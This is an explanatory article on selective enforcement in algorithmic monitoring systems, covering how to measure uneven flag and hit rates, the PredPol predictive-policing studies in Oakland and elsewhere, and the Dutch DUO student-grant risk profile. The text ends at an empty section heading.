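# Selective enforcement in AI monitoring systems and how outsiders can detect it

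## What selective enforcement is and where it enters a monitoring system

Selective enforcement is the uneven application of a rule to cases that are alike in the ways relevant to the rule. For example, two claimants make the same mistake on the same benefit form, and an inspector investigates only one of them. The term comes from law, where it describes police officers, prosecutors and regulators choosing whom to pursue. Some choice is unavoidable because no authority can pursue every violation, and lawyers usually call it an abuse only when it is driven by prejudice or corruption.

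Much of that choice is now made through monitoring systems. A monitoring system includes the software and the whole chain around it, from collecting records to scoring, flagging, human review, investigation and penalty. The operator is the agency or company that runs the chain. An outside auditor is anyone who tests the system without working for the operator, such as a journalist, researcher, regulator or litigant. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, noted in *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) that many agencies were considering algorithms for monitoring compliance, choosing whom to inspect or audit, and gathering evidence. It also warned that such tools can spread a harmful bias widely. A skewed score can distort every file in the country, far more than one prejudiced inspector's caseload.

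Uneven enforcement can be deliberate, as when an official tells inspectors to leave a friend's firm alone. It can be accidental, as when a gap in the data or an old office habit steers checks towards some people. It can also be justified, when the operator can show a good reason to look harder at some cases. All three may produce the same disparity in the statistics, so a disparity is a reason to investigate but is not enough to establish the cause.

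### Inaccuracy and open prioritising

A system can be very inaccurate without being selective. In 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, an automated system for finding fraud in unemployment insurance. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, recounts that over two years the state used it to accuse more than 40,000 people, with no human involvement, and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. MiDAS ran on incomplete data and did not separate fraud from innocent mistakes. Those faults would be just as serious if they affected every claimant equally, and the way to fix them is to make the system more accurate. But enforcement can be selective even when it is perfectly accurate. If inspectors record only real violations but visit only the restaurants on one side of a river, the restaurants on the other side are still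 exempt in practice.

The two faults often overlap. From 2018 the US Social Security Administration used a commercial product called Accurint to look for undeclared property owned by people on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for very poor people who are elderly or disabled. Accurint matched people to property records on first and last name alone. This method is inaccurate, and its errors fall unevenly. A quarter of the Hispanic population of the United States shares 26 surnames, according to census figures that Gilman cites, so a Hispanic claimant is more likely to share a name with a stranger who owns property.

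Prioritising differs from selective enforcement. The Dutch tax authority checks deductions for an owner-occupied home more often in the year of purchase because, it says, first claims contain errors far more often than average. The example comes from the *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), a framework for testing risk profiles for discrimination by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch national human rights institute. The tax authority names its criterion, the criterion is clearly relevant to errors, and an outsider could check the claim against the figures. Prioritising becomes selective enforcement when the extra risk turns out not to exist, or when the criterion is a proxy, a neutral-looking characteristic that tracks a protected one, as address may track ethnicity.

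### Measuring unevenness

A hypothetical city pays a housing grant to 10,000 people, half in Eastside and half in Westside. In each district, 200 recipients break the rules. The base rate, which is the share of a group that breaks the rules whether or not anyone catches them, is therefore 4% in both districts. The city has a file on every recipient, so its coverage, the share of relevant activity that a monitoring system sees, is complete. It selects people for investigation at random within each district, but it investigates 20% of recipients in Eastside and only 5% in Westside.

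| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rule-breakers (base rate) | 200 (4%) | 200 (4%) |
| People picked for a check (flag rate) | 1,000 (20%) | 250 (5%) |
| Rule-breakers caught | 40 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 4% | 4% |
| Honest people picked | 960 | 240 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| False positive share | 19.2% | 4.8% |

The flag rate is the share of a group that the system marks for a closer look. The hit rate is the share of those checked who turn out to have broken the rule. Two other measures describe the burden on the innocent. The false positive rate is the share of people who broke no rule, 4,800 in each district, that the system wrongly flags. The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the whole group of 5,000. The two are close when violations are rare, but a report that labels one as the other can still mislead.

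Fraud is equally common in the two districts, but the list of offenders has 40 names from Eastside and 10 from Westside because the city checked Eastside more. Someone who saw only the list might conclude that Eastside has four times as much fraud. If the city used the list to plan next year's checks, it would send its inspectors back to Eastside.

The hit rate misleads in the opposite direction. An auditor who compared only hit rates would find 4% in both districts and pass the city, although an honest person in Eastside is four times as likely to be investigated as one in the other district, and a dishonest person four times as likely to be caught. The hit rate in each district matches the base rate there because the city draws names by lot within the district. Random checks, which are investigations of cases drawn by lot, are therefore useful to auditors for measuring how common violations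 are without distortion from the system's own selection, but they do not show whether the city checks both districts at the same rate.

Hit rates are even harder to interpret when officers choose whom to search based on what they see. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) explains that two racial groups can have the same hit rate even though officers search one of them on less evidence. Comparing search rates as well does not solve this problem, because *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an example in which hit rates and search rates both point to discrimination against the wrong group.

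Overall accuracy can also mislead. COMPAS is a score that courts in several US states have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a draft report to ACUS, the vendor's own audits looked at accuracy, which was about equal for Black and white defendants. They therefore missed that the score tended to put Black defendants in too high a risk category and white defendants in too low a one. An auditor needs several measures for this reason. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) draws on earlier proofs to show that no system can in general equalise all of them when groups differ in base rate or in the quality of the data about them.

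### From coverage to appeal

In the housing example, the unevenness entered only at the draw. In a real system it can enter at many more points, starting with coverage. Cameras, patrols and data-sharing agreements reach some people more than others, and later steps can't flag what nobody recorded.

Unequal coverage also does more damage than the fourfold gap in the example suggests. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models one group as having two to four times another's exposure to surveillance, and finds that the gap in false alerts exceeds twentyfold near certain critical thresholds. To see how a gap can compound, suppose an alert requires three independent coincidences, each three times as likely for a person under heavier surveillance. That person is then 27 times as likely to set off a false alert. In the paper's model, only equal data collection can remove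 the gap, not adjustments to the threshold.

The records come next, and they reflect past enforcement as well as past behaviour. Arrest data, for example, show offences where police were present to make arrests. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares an algorithm that allocates patrols from historical crime data with one that uses cameras spread evenly across a city. Either may send more patrols into minority neighbourhoods, leading to more mistaken stops there. The paper treats this disparity as especially troubling when the forecasts rest on historical data, because past injustice has shaped the patterns in that data. Monitoring a city evenly therefore removes one common cause of unequal results, but does not guarantee equal ones.

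The system uses the records to give each case a score or rank. Scores can still reflect race or nationality after these are deleted from the inputs, because postcodes and other proxies can carry much of the same information. The operator then sets a threshold above which a case goes forward, often based on how many cases its staff have time to check. When the threshold is high, a small difference between two groups' average scores can become a large difference in how often each group is checked.

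After that, people usually decide. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in US child protection, examined which reports of possible neglect or abuse staff chose to investigate. Black children were nearly twice as likely to be investigated as other children with the same algorithmic risk score, so the score cannot explain the gap. Giving staff access to the algorithm appeared to cut investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, which would mean that it reduced a disparity introduced by staff. However, Black children were a small part of the sample, and the estimate of the reduction is imprecise.

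Investigations vary in depth as well as in number. An inspector who spends two days on one file and an hour on another will find more in the first, even if the two are equally compliant. Staff may also treat a flag as evidence of wrongdoing. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens says that someone who fits a risk profile is no more a suspect than someone chosen at random, and tells agencies to guard against treating such people as partly guilty.

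Sometimes people are penalized before anyone investigates. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, California ran ten million unemployment claims through a commercial product, Fraud Detect, which marked 1.1 million of them as suspicious. Payments stopped for all of those claimants. More than 600,000 of the claims later proved legitimate, according to a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, that Gilman cites. The product therefore flagged 11% of claims, more than half of them wrongly, and at least 6% of all claimants temporarily lost income although they had done nothing wrong.

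Appeals correct some errors, but only for people who can use them. Gilman points to the shortage of lawyers for poor claimants and to hearings in which nobody can examine the software behind the accusation; in Michigan, the automatic notices even led people to admit fraud inadvertently. If two people receive the same wrongful penalty and one wins an appeal while the other pays, only the one who paid stays on file as a confirmed offender, and the next round of scoring can use that record.

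Selection happens at many points, including the decision to send more inspectors to one district than another. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens therefore advises agencies to separate these points and test each one. A fair result for the algorithm does not show whether the office acts fairly on its output.

### Design choices and deployment choices

Some of this unevenness comes from the people who build the model and some from the people who run it. Design choices determine which features the model uses, which past cases count as examples of a violation (the training labels), and what the model should maximise. If developers count honest mistakes as fraud when they train a model, it will single out people who struggle with forms. An agency that wants to catch as many violators as possible will also check different people from one that wants to recover as much money as possible. Amnesty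 International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a report on risk profiling by governments, argues that even flawless data would produce discriminatory results if the goal itself directs scrutiny at marginalised people.

Deployment choices cover where the system runs, where the threshold is set, who is exempt, and who acts on the alerts. The Dutch government used a welfare fraud system called SyRI only in what it called "problem neighbourhoods". When a court in The Hague struck SyRI down in 2020, as Gilman recounts, it pointed to the risk that this use would unintentionally discriminate against immigrants and people of low socio-economic status. Running the same software on every address in the country would have much reduced that particular risk.

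The evidence an outside auditor needs depends on this distinction. An auditor can find a skewed label or a proxy among the features by examining source code and training data, but needs logs, internal instructions or results broken down by group to find that one regional office ignores half its alerts or that a whole class of firms never enters the system.

### The case for risk-based targeting

Not every departure from the lottery is suspect. ACUS observes that agencies must oversee a growing number of people, firms and products without matching growth in staff. Random checks use most of that staff's time on people who have done nothing wrong. In the housing example, 1,000 random checks across the city would catch about 40 rule-breakers and disturb 960 honest people. If a score could pick out 1,000 recipients of whom 20% break the rules, checking them instead would catch 200 and disturb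 800. Effective targeting is better for the agency and for honest recipients as a group, but it shifts the burden to honest people who resemble offenders and largely leaves alone the violators in the low-risk group.

There is some evidence that using a model to target inspections can work. In a pilot with the University of Chicago, the US Environmental Protection Agency used a model to choose which facilities to inspect and improved its detection of hazardous-waste violations by 47%, according to Karanicolas. But facilities are a favourable case, because the materials a plant handles and its past performance bear fairly directly on its waste, whereas predicting benefit fraud means guessing at individuals' conduct from their circumstances.

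Amnesty International rejects the argument for targeting altogether when it is applied to people. It finds remarkably little published evidence that risk profiling is effective in practice, and it wants states to ban the method in law enforcement, migration and social security. In announcing the report, Amnesty International (2026) also challenges the premise that resources are scarce, which in its view turns poverty from a political problem into one of efficiency. This second objection is weaker, because an agency with twice the staff would still disturb fewer honest people if it could tell where violations were likely. The objection about evidence is stronger, because the case for targeting depends on risk scores doing better than random selection, and an operator that never selects at random has little means of knowing whether they do. A modest share of random checks is therefore worthwhile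 even for an agency that believes in targeting.

The College voor de Rechten van de Mens reports no consensus on whether risk profiling works. It does not call for a ban, but concludes that an agency must show in each case that profiling works or stop using it.

### Discrimination in European and American law

Whether uneven enforcement is legal depends on whom it affects and, in the United States, on what the operator intended.

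European law separates direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people in comparable situations differently because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, indirect discrimination depends on the practice's effect and requires no intent (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*). The operator can still defend the practice by showing an objective justification. In the Dutch framework, this means showing that the profile serves a legitimate aim, is suitable for achieving it, is necessary because no less burdensome alternative exists, and does harm only in proportion to the gain. The College voor de Rechten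 van de Mens describes using race itself as a factor in a general risk profile as always prohibited, so an agency that does this has no such defence.

The College also holds that being selected for a check is itself a disadvantage, even if the person never notices the check and it finds nothing, because selection raises their chance of a penalty. On that view, Eastside's honest residents have something to complain about, but they would have difficulty finding out. A claimant must first show that the practice disproportionately affects a protected group, and Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a person who sees only their own case cannot make that comparison.

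American law sets a higher bar. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose to establish a violation of the constitutional guarantee of equal protection; a racially disproportionate impact is not enough by itself. The same requirement applies to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades federal regulations under Title VI also prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, although private plaintiffs could no longer sue to enforce that prohibition after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the prohibition from its own regulations, arguing that liability for effects goes beyond the statute and pushes organisations into racial balancing that the Constitution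 forbids. The Department of Transportation has since made the same change.

Gilman notes that no American court has yet ruled on a welfare algorithm under anti-discrimination law, so how judges would apply the intent requirement is partly guesswork. In the housing example, if most Eastside residents belonged to one ethnic minority, a European court could ask the city to justify checking them four times as often, and with equal base rates the city would struggle to do so. In an American court, the same figures would help the residents only as evidence of the city's intent.

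## Predictive policing in Oakland and in the PredPol cities

Police forces have long used crime records to decide where to patrol. Predictive policing leaves part of that decision to software, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. PredPol, the product researchers have studied most, forecasts only places. According to The Markup, a technology news outlet, professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, derived it from a model of earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011.

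### From crime records to patrol maps

PredPol divides a city into boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side and scores every box for every police shift. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, a study of one large American jurisdiction, gives the formula from an article by people affiliated with the company:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in the box at time t, and μ is the box's constant background rate. The sum covers the crimes already recorded there, which happened at times tᵢ. Each crime immediately raises λ(t) by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. λ(t) is therefore high in boxes with a long history of recorded crime or a recent burst of it.

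PredPol uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, not race or income. In Jabri's jurisdiction, each shift's patrol map showed the 24 highest-scoring boxes in each district, and officers were told to visit them between calls. A crime affects the map only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it, so a box's score partly reflects how heavily police patrol it, as well as how much crime occurs there.

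### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what PredPol's formula does with uneven records. They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, and chose drug offences because public health surveys collect data on drug use. They used a synthetic population of Oakland, California, a set of simulated residents matching the city's real demographics. They combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

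The estimated rate of drug use varied little across Oakland, but drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each grid square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups. In another run, they assumed that officers sent to a flagged square would record 20% more crime there, and fed the extra incidents back into the algorithm. Its forecasts for the flagged squares rose further and further above those for the rest of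 the city.

PredPol objected to the choice of offence. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that the company did not forecast drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods", according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* (2016). In his doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) replied that journalists had found emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences it could predict for the San Francisco police. Some customers did use the software to predict drug crime. The Markup later counted nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey.

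Other critics pointed out that people do not always take drugs where they live, so a map of users' homes is not a map of drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit research organisation. She wrote that about 65% of the Oakland incidents concerned possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. This is a fair answer for possession, but not for the remaining third or so of incidents. Those include dealing, which she agreed was less likely to happen near the offender's home. The survey was also national, so the local estimates are approximate. These errors could explain some of the mismatch between the maps, but they could hardly explain a 200-fold concentration of arrests.

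### How the feedback loop works

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why forecasts and records can reinforce each other. It models a police force with one officer and two districts as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows the district. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the district it represents. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Each district's chance of being patrolled is therefore proportional to its share of recorded incidents, and only crimes found on patrol are added to the record.

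Suppose North starts with 60 incidents on record and South with 40, perhaps because an earlier police chief preferred to patrol North. Crime is now equal in the two districts, and a day of patrol in either one has a 20% chance of finding an incident. In a round of 100 days, North receives about 60 days of patrol, which produce 12 incidents, and South receives 40 days, which produce 8. The record is now 72 to 48, and North's share is still 60%. The table shows how the record changes on average over ten rounds, with and without the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose.

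| After round | Record without correction (North / South) | North's share of patrols | Record with correction (North / South) | North's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 40 | 60% | 60 / 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 72 / 48 | 60% | 64.8 / 44.8 | 59.1% |
| 2 | 84 / 56 | 60% | 69.6 / 49.6 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 96 / 64 | 60% | 74.5 / 54.5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 180 / 120 | 60% | 108.9 / 88.9 | 55.1% |

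Without the correction, the old imbalance stays proportionally the same, and further patrolling will never reveal that the districts are alike. But the gap in the raw counts grows from 20 incidents to 60, which a police chief could easily mistake for mounting evidence against North.

North's eventual share also depends on chance. Ensign and colleagues show that it settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 and 40 incidents, the final share is typically within about five percentage points of 60%. With only 3 and 2, the typical deviation is 20 points, so a few chance finds in the first weeks could permanently affect where police patrol.

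The feedback loop runs away if the districts' crime rates differ even slightly. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually receives every patrol, although a proportionate split would give it only 52%. This can take a very long time. If the 11% district started with 40 recorded incidents and the other with 60, they would on average have nearly 7,000 incidents on record between them before the 11% district caught up. The process is faster when the software discards old records, as PredPol does, because each new incident then carries more weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with figures from Oakland, giving each recorded incident a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 days, patrols converged entirely on the district with more estimated drug use, although it had only 56.7% of the two districts' total.

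Their correction gives less weight to incidents found where a patrol was already likely. When the officer finds a crime in North, the department enters it in the record only with a probability equal to South's current share of patrols, and vice versa. In the first round of the example, it keeps 40% of North's 12 incidents and 60% of South's 8, which is 4.8 from each. Districts with equal crime now add equally to the record, and the old imbalance slowly fades. But the department throws away more than half of its data. It could instead keep every incident and weight each one by the inverse of its district's chance of a patrol, a standard technique in survey statistics. Sending the officer to a district chosen at random each day would also reveal the true rates.

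A police force can apply the correction without access to the software's code, because the correction only filters the data that goes in. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on two Oakland districts in 300 simulated years. The unfiltered forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right split between the districts, while the filtered ones stayed around it. Their proof assumes, however, that the amount of crime officers find in an hour of patrol is proportional to how much there is. If officers in one district stop and search more people per hour, they will record more crime there, and the correction will not remove the difference.

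### What PredPol predicted in 38 jurisdictions

Lum and Isaac had an outside measure of crime but no forecasts that a police force had received. The news outlets The Markup and Gizmodo obtained such forecasts for an analysis published in 2021. A page on the Los Angeles police website linked to cloud storage that PredPol had left without a password. The journalists downloaded its contents in June 2020 and January 2021, collecting 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. They dropped foreign and private customers, agencies with less than six months of data, and predictions from outside the dates when an agency was using the software. That left more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties.

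The journalists matched each prediction to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then ranked each jurisdiction's block groups by number of predictions and compared the residents of the top 5% and bottom 5% with the jurisdiction's whole population.

In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted block groups than of the whole jurisdiction. White residents were over-represented in the least-targeted block groups in 28 jurisdictions, and low-income households were over-represented in the most-targeted block groups in 27. In 22 jurisdictions, more than three-quarters of public housing sites were in block groups with more predictions than the median. One block group in Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 predictions in under two years, or 19 a day. PredPol said that Jacksonville received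 duplicate predictions because it had set up too many shifts.

The relationship was weaker across all block groups than at the extremes. The median correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of the population was 0.16, and for the white share −0.26. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern. In some of them, many predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks or main roads, and the method attributed these to nearby residents. Block groups are also much larger than PredPol's boxes, so the journalists checked 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In about two-thirds, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block around it, so using block groups had hidden some of the disparity in those areas.

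MacDonald called the data incomplete and erroneous, partly because it included test reports generated after customers had left, although the journalists had removed predictions outside the confirmed dates. He also said that the software had no demographic information and that the heavily targeted areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The analysis cannot refute this explanation because it has no independent measure of crime. It shows that flag rates differed with who lived in an area, but not how much of that difference came from differences in crime rates.

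A team led by one of PredPol's founders had already found a similar disparity in 2018. It calculated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The team devised a version with a smaller disparity and somewhat lower accuracy. PredPol did not adopt that version, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

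### Effects on arrests

A prediction affects residents only if officers act on it. The Markup and Gizmodo filed more than 100 public records requests, but almost every agency refused to say how its officers had responded to predictions. Plainfield, New Jersey, released records showing a response to fewer than 2% of predictions, but those records may be incomplete. In the jurisdictions that supplied arrest data, the journalists found no strong link between predictions and arrests.

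Field studies provide better evidence on this point. Brantingham and colleagues (2018), a team that included founders of PredPol, analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which officers received hot spots chosen by the algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use. The trial also used the department's own analysts as the standard, so an algorithm that perfectly copied an existing bias would have passed.

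Jabri compared places that received a patrol box with similar places that did not, in a jurisdiction of more than a million residents that she does not name. On 20 November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol forecast, which changed the boxes on the patrol map. The software kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to officers, and she used these as a comparison group with similar predicted risk.

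Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, a drop of nearly 30%, and did not move to the surrounding area. Arrests for serious violent crime also fell for white people, but not comparably for Black people, so the racial disparity widened. This result is statistically significant when the surrounding boxes are included (p = 0.019) but only marginally significant for the boxes alone (p = 0.085). For traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, arrests of Black people appeared to rise, again with marginal significance. Jabri had no data on where officers went and inferred their presence from the boxes, so these results measure the effect of marking a box on the map, whether or not officers patrolled it.

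The two studies can both be right, because officers in Los Angeles had hot spots to patrol under either method, whereas Jabri measured the effect of making a place a hot spot at all. Together, they suggest that concentrating patrols can widen racial disparities in arrests and that it may matter little whether a person or an algorithm picks the places.

Jabri's findings also complicate the theory of the feedback loop. In the urn model, a patrol can only add to the record, but in practice it also deters burglary and robbery, which lowers the box's future score. For offences that officers find by looking, such as traffic violations or drug possession, more patrols mean more recorded crime. The loop is therefore most dangerous when a department feeds such offences into the software, which PredPol said it told customers not to do.

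### Why victims' reports do not solve the problem

A department could rely only on calls from the public and leave out crimes that officers discover. This removes the direct link from patrols to records. Ensign and colleagues found that mixing the two sources reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. When their formula weights both sources equally in the Oakland pair, the busier district ends up with about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct 56.7%. With discovered crime alone, it ends up with 100%. But they assume that people everywhere report the same fraction of crimes.

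That assumption is false. Isaac cites an analysis of the US crime victimisation survey from 1973 to 2005 in which victims reported only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, with lower rates among non-white and male victims. Suppose North and South each have 100 burglaries a year, but victims report 60 in North and 40 in South. The record is again 60 to 40, but the correction does not help this time because it adjusts only for where patrols went. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of this problem for Bogotá, in which Akpinar and colleagues found fewer predicted hot spots in districts with low reporting, regardless of how much crime they had. Predictive policing can therefore be unfair by giving a district too little protection as well as by policing it too heavily.

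How often people report crime also depends on the police. Isaac describes a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household larceny. Distrust of the police can reduce reporting. Another study he cites estimated that minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected after Milwaukee police officers beat Frank Jude. Jabri found more calls about gunfire in boxes on the patrol map, possibly because people are more willing to call when officers are nearby. Forecasts based on public reports can therefore reflect past policing too, and MacDonald's statement that residents in targeted areas reported more crime does not show that they suffered more crime.

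### Comparing systems in Baltimore

A police department that stops using predictive software will usually still map hot spots from past crime. Semsar and colleagues therefore simulated both approaches on Baltimore crime records from 2019 and 2020. They compared PredPol with kernel density estimation, which smooths past incidents into a heat map, using either one month or one year of records. The simulation ran for 300 days in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether the system received public reports as well as crimes that officers detected. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood, so three officers there would together detect a crime 87.5% of the time.

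Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in policing relative to crime. However, inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month heat map, and in three under the one-year version, which drew on a longer history and changed more slowly. PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear with longer use.

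The direction of the bias depended on which crimes PredPol used. When it used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods in most settings, but when it used all crimes, they shifted towards white ones. An auditor therefore cannot assume that Oakland's results will hold elsewhere, or that one city will show the same bias for every offence.

The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, applies a single reporting rate of 40% to every neighbourhood, and leaves out deterrence. "Fair" in this study means proportionate to recorded crime. If Baltimore's records over-represent some neighbourhoods, as Oakland's drug arrests did, a system could score well on this measure and still over-police those neighbourhoods.

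### Enforcement bias in Chicago

Uneven policing can also appear in how officers respond to crimes they already know about. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, describe a crime-prediction algorithm that Rotaru and colleagues published in 2022 using Chicago's public crime logs. Its developers modelled arrests separately from crimes and found that when crime rose, arrests rose in wealthier areas but fell in poorer ones, without a matching fall in crime there. They called this "enforcement bias" and attributed it to limited police resources and a preference for wealthier neighbourhoods.

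This is compatible with the Oakland finding, even though poor areas here appear to receive too little enforcement, because a neighbourhood can have many drug arrests and still get a weak response to burglary. The Chicago comparison is useful to outside auditors because it starts from crimes already in the log and does not need an estimate of total crime, though the developers acknowledged that uneven reporting and surveillance affect the log.

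Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 researchers, officials and members of community organisations, and found no agreement on how to respond to evidence of disparities in policing. Some wanted to use the evidence to allocate patrols more fairly. Others, including people with experience of the criminal justice system, saw it as a reason to reject predictive tools and invest in communities instead. A measured disparity in arrests is compatible with either view, because it does not show whether the better-policed area has the right amount of policing.

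### What police forces use

Isaac's 2018 dissertation cited a survey of the 50 largest American police forces in which more than 30 had adopted or were exploring predictive policing. PredPol has since lost many of its customers. Los Angeles stopped using its software in April 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and when The Markup and Gizmodo contacted its customers that year, 11 of the 13 agencies that replied had stopped using the software. Piscataway's police chief called it useless, and West Springfield, Massachusetts, had never passed the predictions on to its officers. Decatur, Georgia, still used it to help plan patrols, and Boone County, Indiana, used it for a general picture of crime.

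Police still use other forms of prediction. Semsar and colleagues report that Baltimore began using predictive models around 2018 and now uses more AI in policing than before. In 2019, Chicago ended its list of people likely to be involved in violence, and officials later announced that the city would drop ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire with microphones, by September 2024. No police force had adopted Rotaru and colleagues' algorithm when Ziosi and Pruss wrote. In Britain, Kent hosted an early field evaluation of predictive patrols, and Isaac reported in 2018 that Kent and London were also considering tools to identify potentially violent gang members. These accounts describe trials and plans, so they do not establish which systems British forces use in 2026.

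## Student grant checks in the Netherlands

From 2012 to June 2023, the Dutch education agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), used a scoring rule to help decide which students to investigate for grant abuse. Unlike PredPol, which scored places, the rule scored people, and it was simple enough to work out by hand. It involved no machine learning, yet DUO's checks fell far more often on students of non-European descent than on students of Dutch origin.

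DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. In 2024 a vocational student received €296.51 a month when living away and €90.85 when living at home, according to Amnesty International's November 2024 briefing *Profiled Without Protection*. Some students therefore register at an address where they do not live. After a newspaper reported on this in 2009, the government tightened enforcement. From December 2011 DUO could send inspectors to students' homes and impose fines. It also no longer had to prove that a student lived with their parents, and only had to show it was plausible that the student did not live at the registered address.

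### The three-factor rule

DUO gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 180. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, set out the formula:

risk score = education factor × (distance-and-age points + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points came from a table, in which a student aged 15 to 18 with the same postcode as their parents got 120 and a student of 25 or over living more than 50 kilometres from their parents got 5. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some older students, depending on their age when they registered away from home and on municipal records. DUO regarded a score of 60 or more as high risk.

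For example, a 23-year-old living three kilometres from their parents got 55 points. Without an adjustment, the final score was 66 for a student at the lowest vocational levels, 55 for one in higher professional education and 44 for one at university. Only the vocational student counted as high risk.

The profile had little evidence behind it. The education ministry later commissioned an investigation from the consulting firm PwC, which interviewed staff and examined about 3,500 documents. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) found that officials and fraud investigators had devised the profile in a workshop from their own experience. In a 2010 pilot, investigators visited about 80 addresses that DUO had picked with the profile, and DUO used the results to refine it. Because the pilot covered only those addresses, it could not show whether students outside the profile broke the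 grant rules just as often. PwC found no formal validation of the profile up to 2023.

### Manual selection and home visits

DUO caseworkers, not the score, decided who received a visit. They went through the files, mainly those in the three highest risk categories, and looked for students who lived with a relative or an unrelated older person, had a long journey to college, or shared a small home with many registered residents. They passed over students who lived in student housing, lived alone, were married or had a child. The instructions listed these criteria without explaining how to weigh them, and caseworkers consulted colleagues only when they felt the need. PwC concluded that nobody could reproduce their selections.

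Exempting student housing may not be neutral, because residents of many Dutch student houses interview candidates for vacant rooms. PwC cites research suggesting that this can encourage discrimination and that students without a migration background are over-represented in such houses. If housemates turned a student away and the student moved in with an aunt instead, the student would not get the exemption and DUO would have a reason to visit.

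Contractors visited unannounced and could ask to see cupboards, clothes and toiletries. If nobody was home, they could question the neighbours. Amnesty International describes the case of Mohammed Elazizi, who had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. Inspectors came four times during the day, when he was often out at an internship or driving a taxi. Three neighbours said they had never seen "a student" there. DUO reclaimed €1,269.60 and fined him €634.80. A court upheld the repayment because DUO's conclusion was plausible, but in a separate case it overturned the fine because that required stronger proof.

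### How the gap widened

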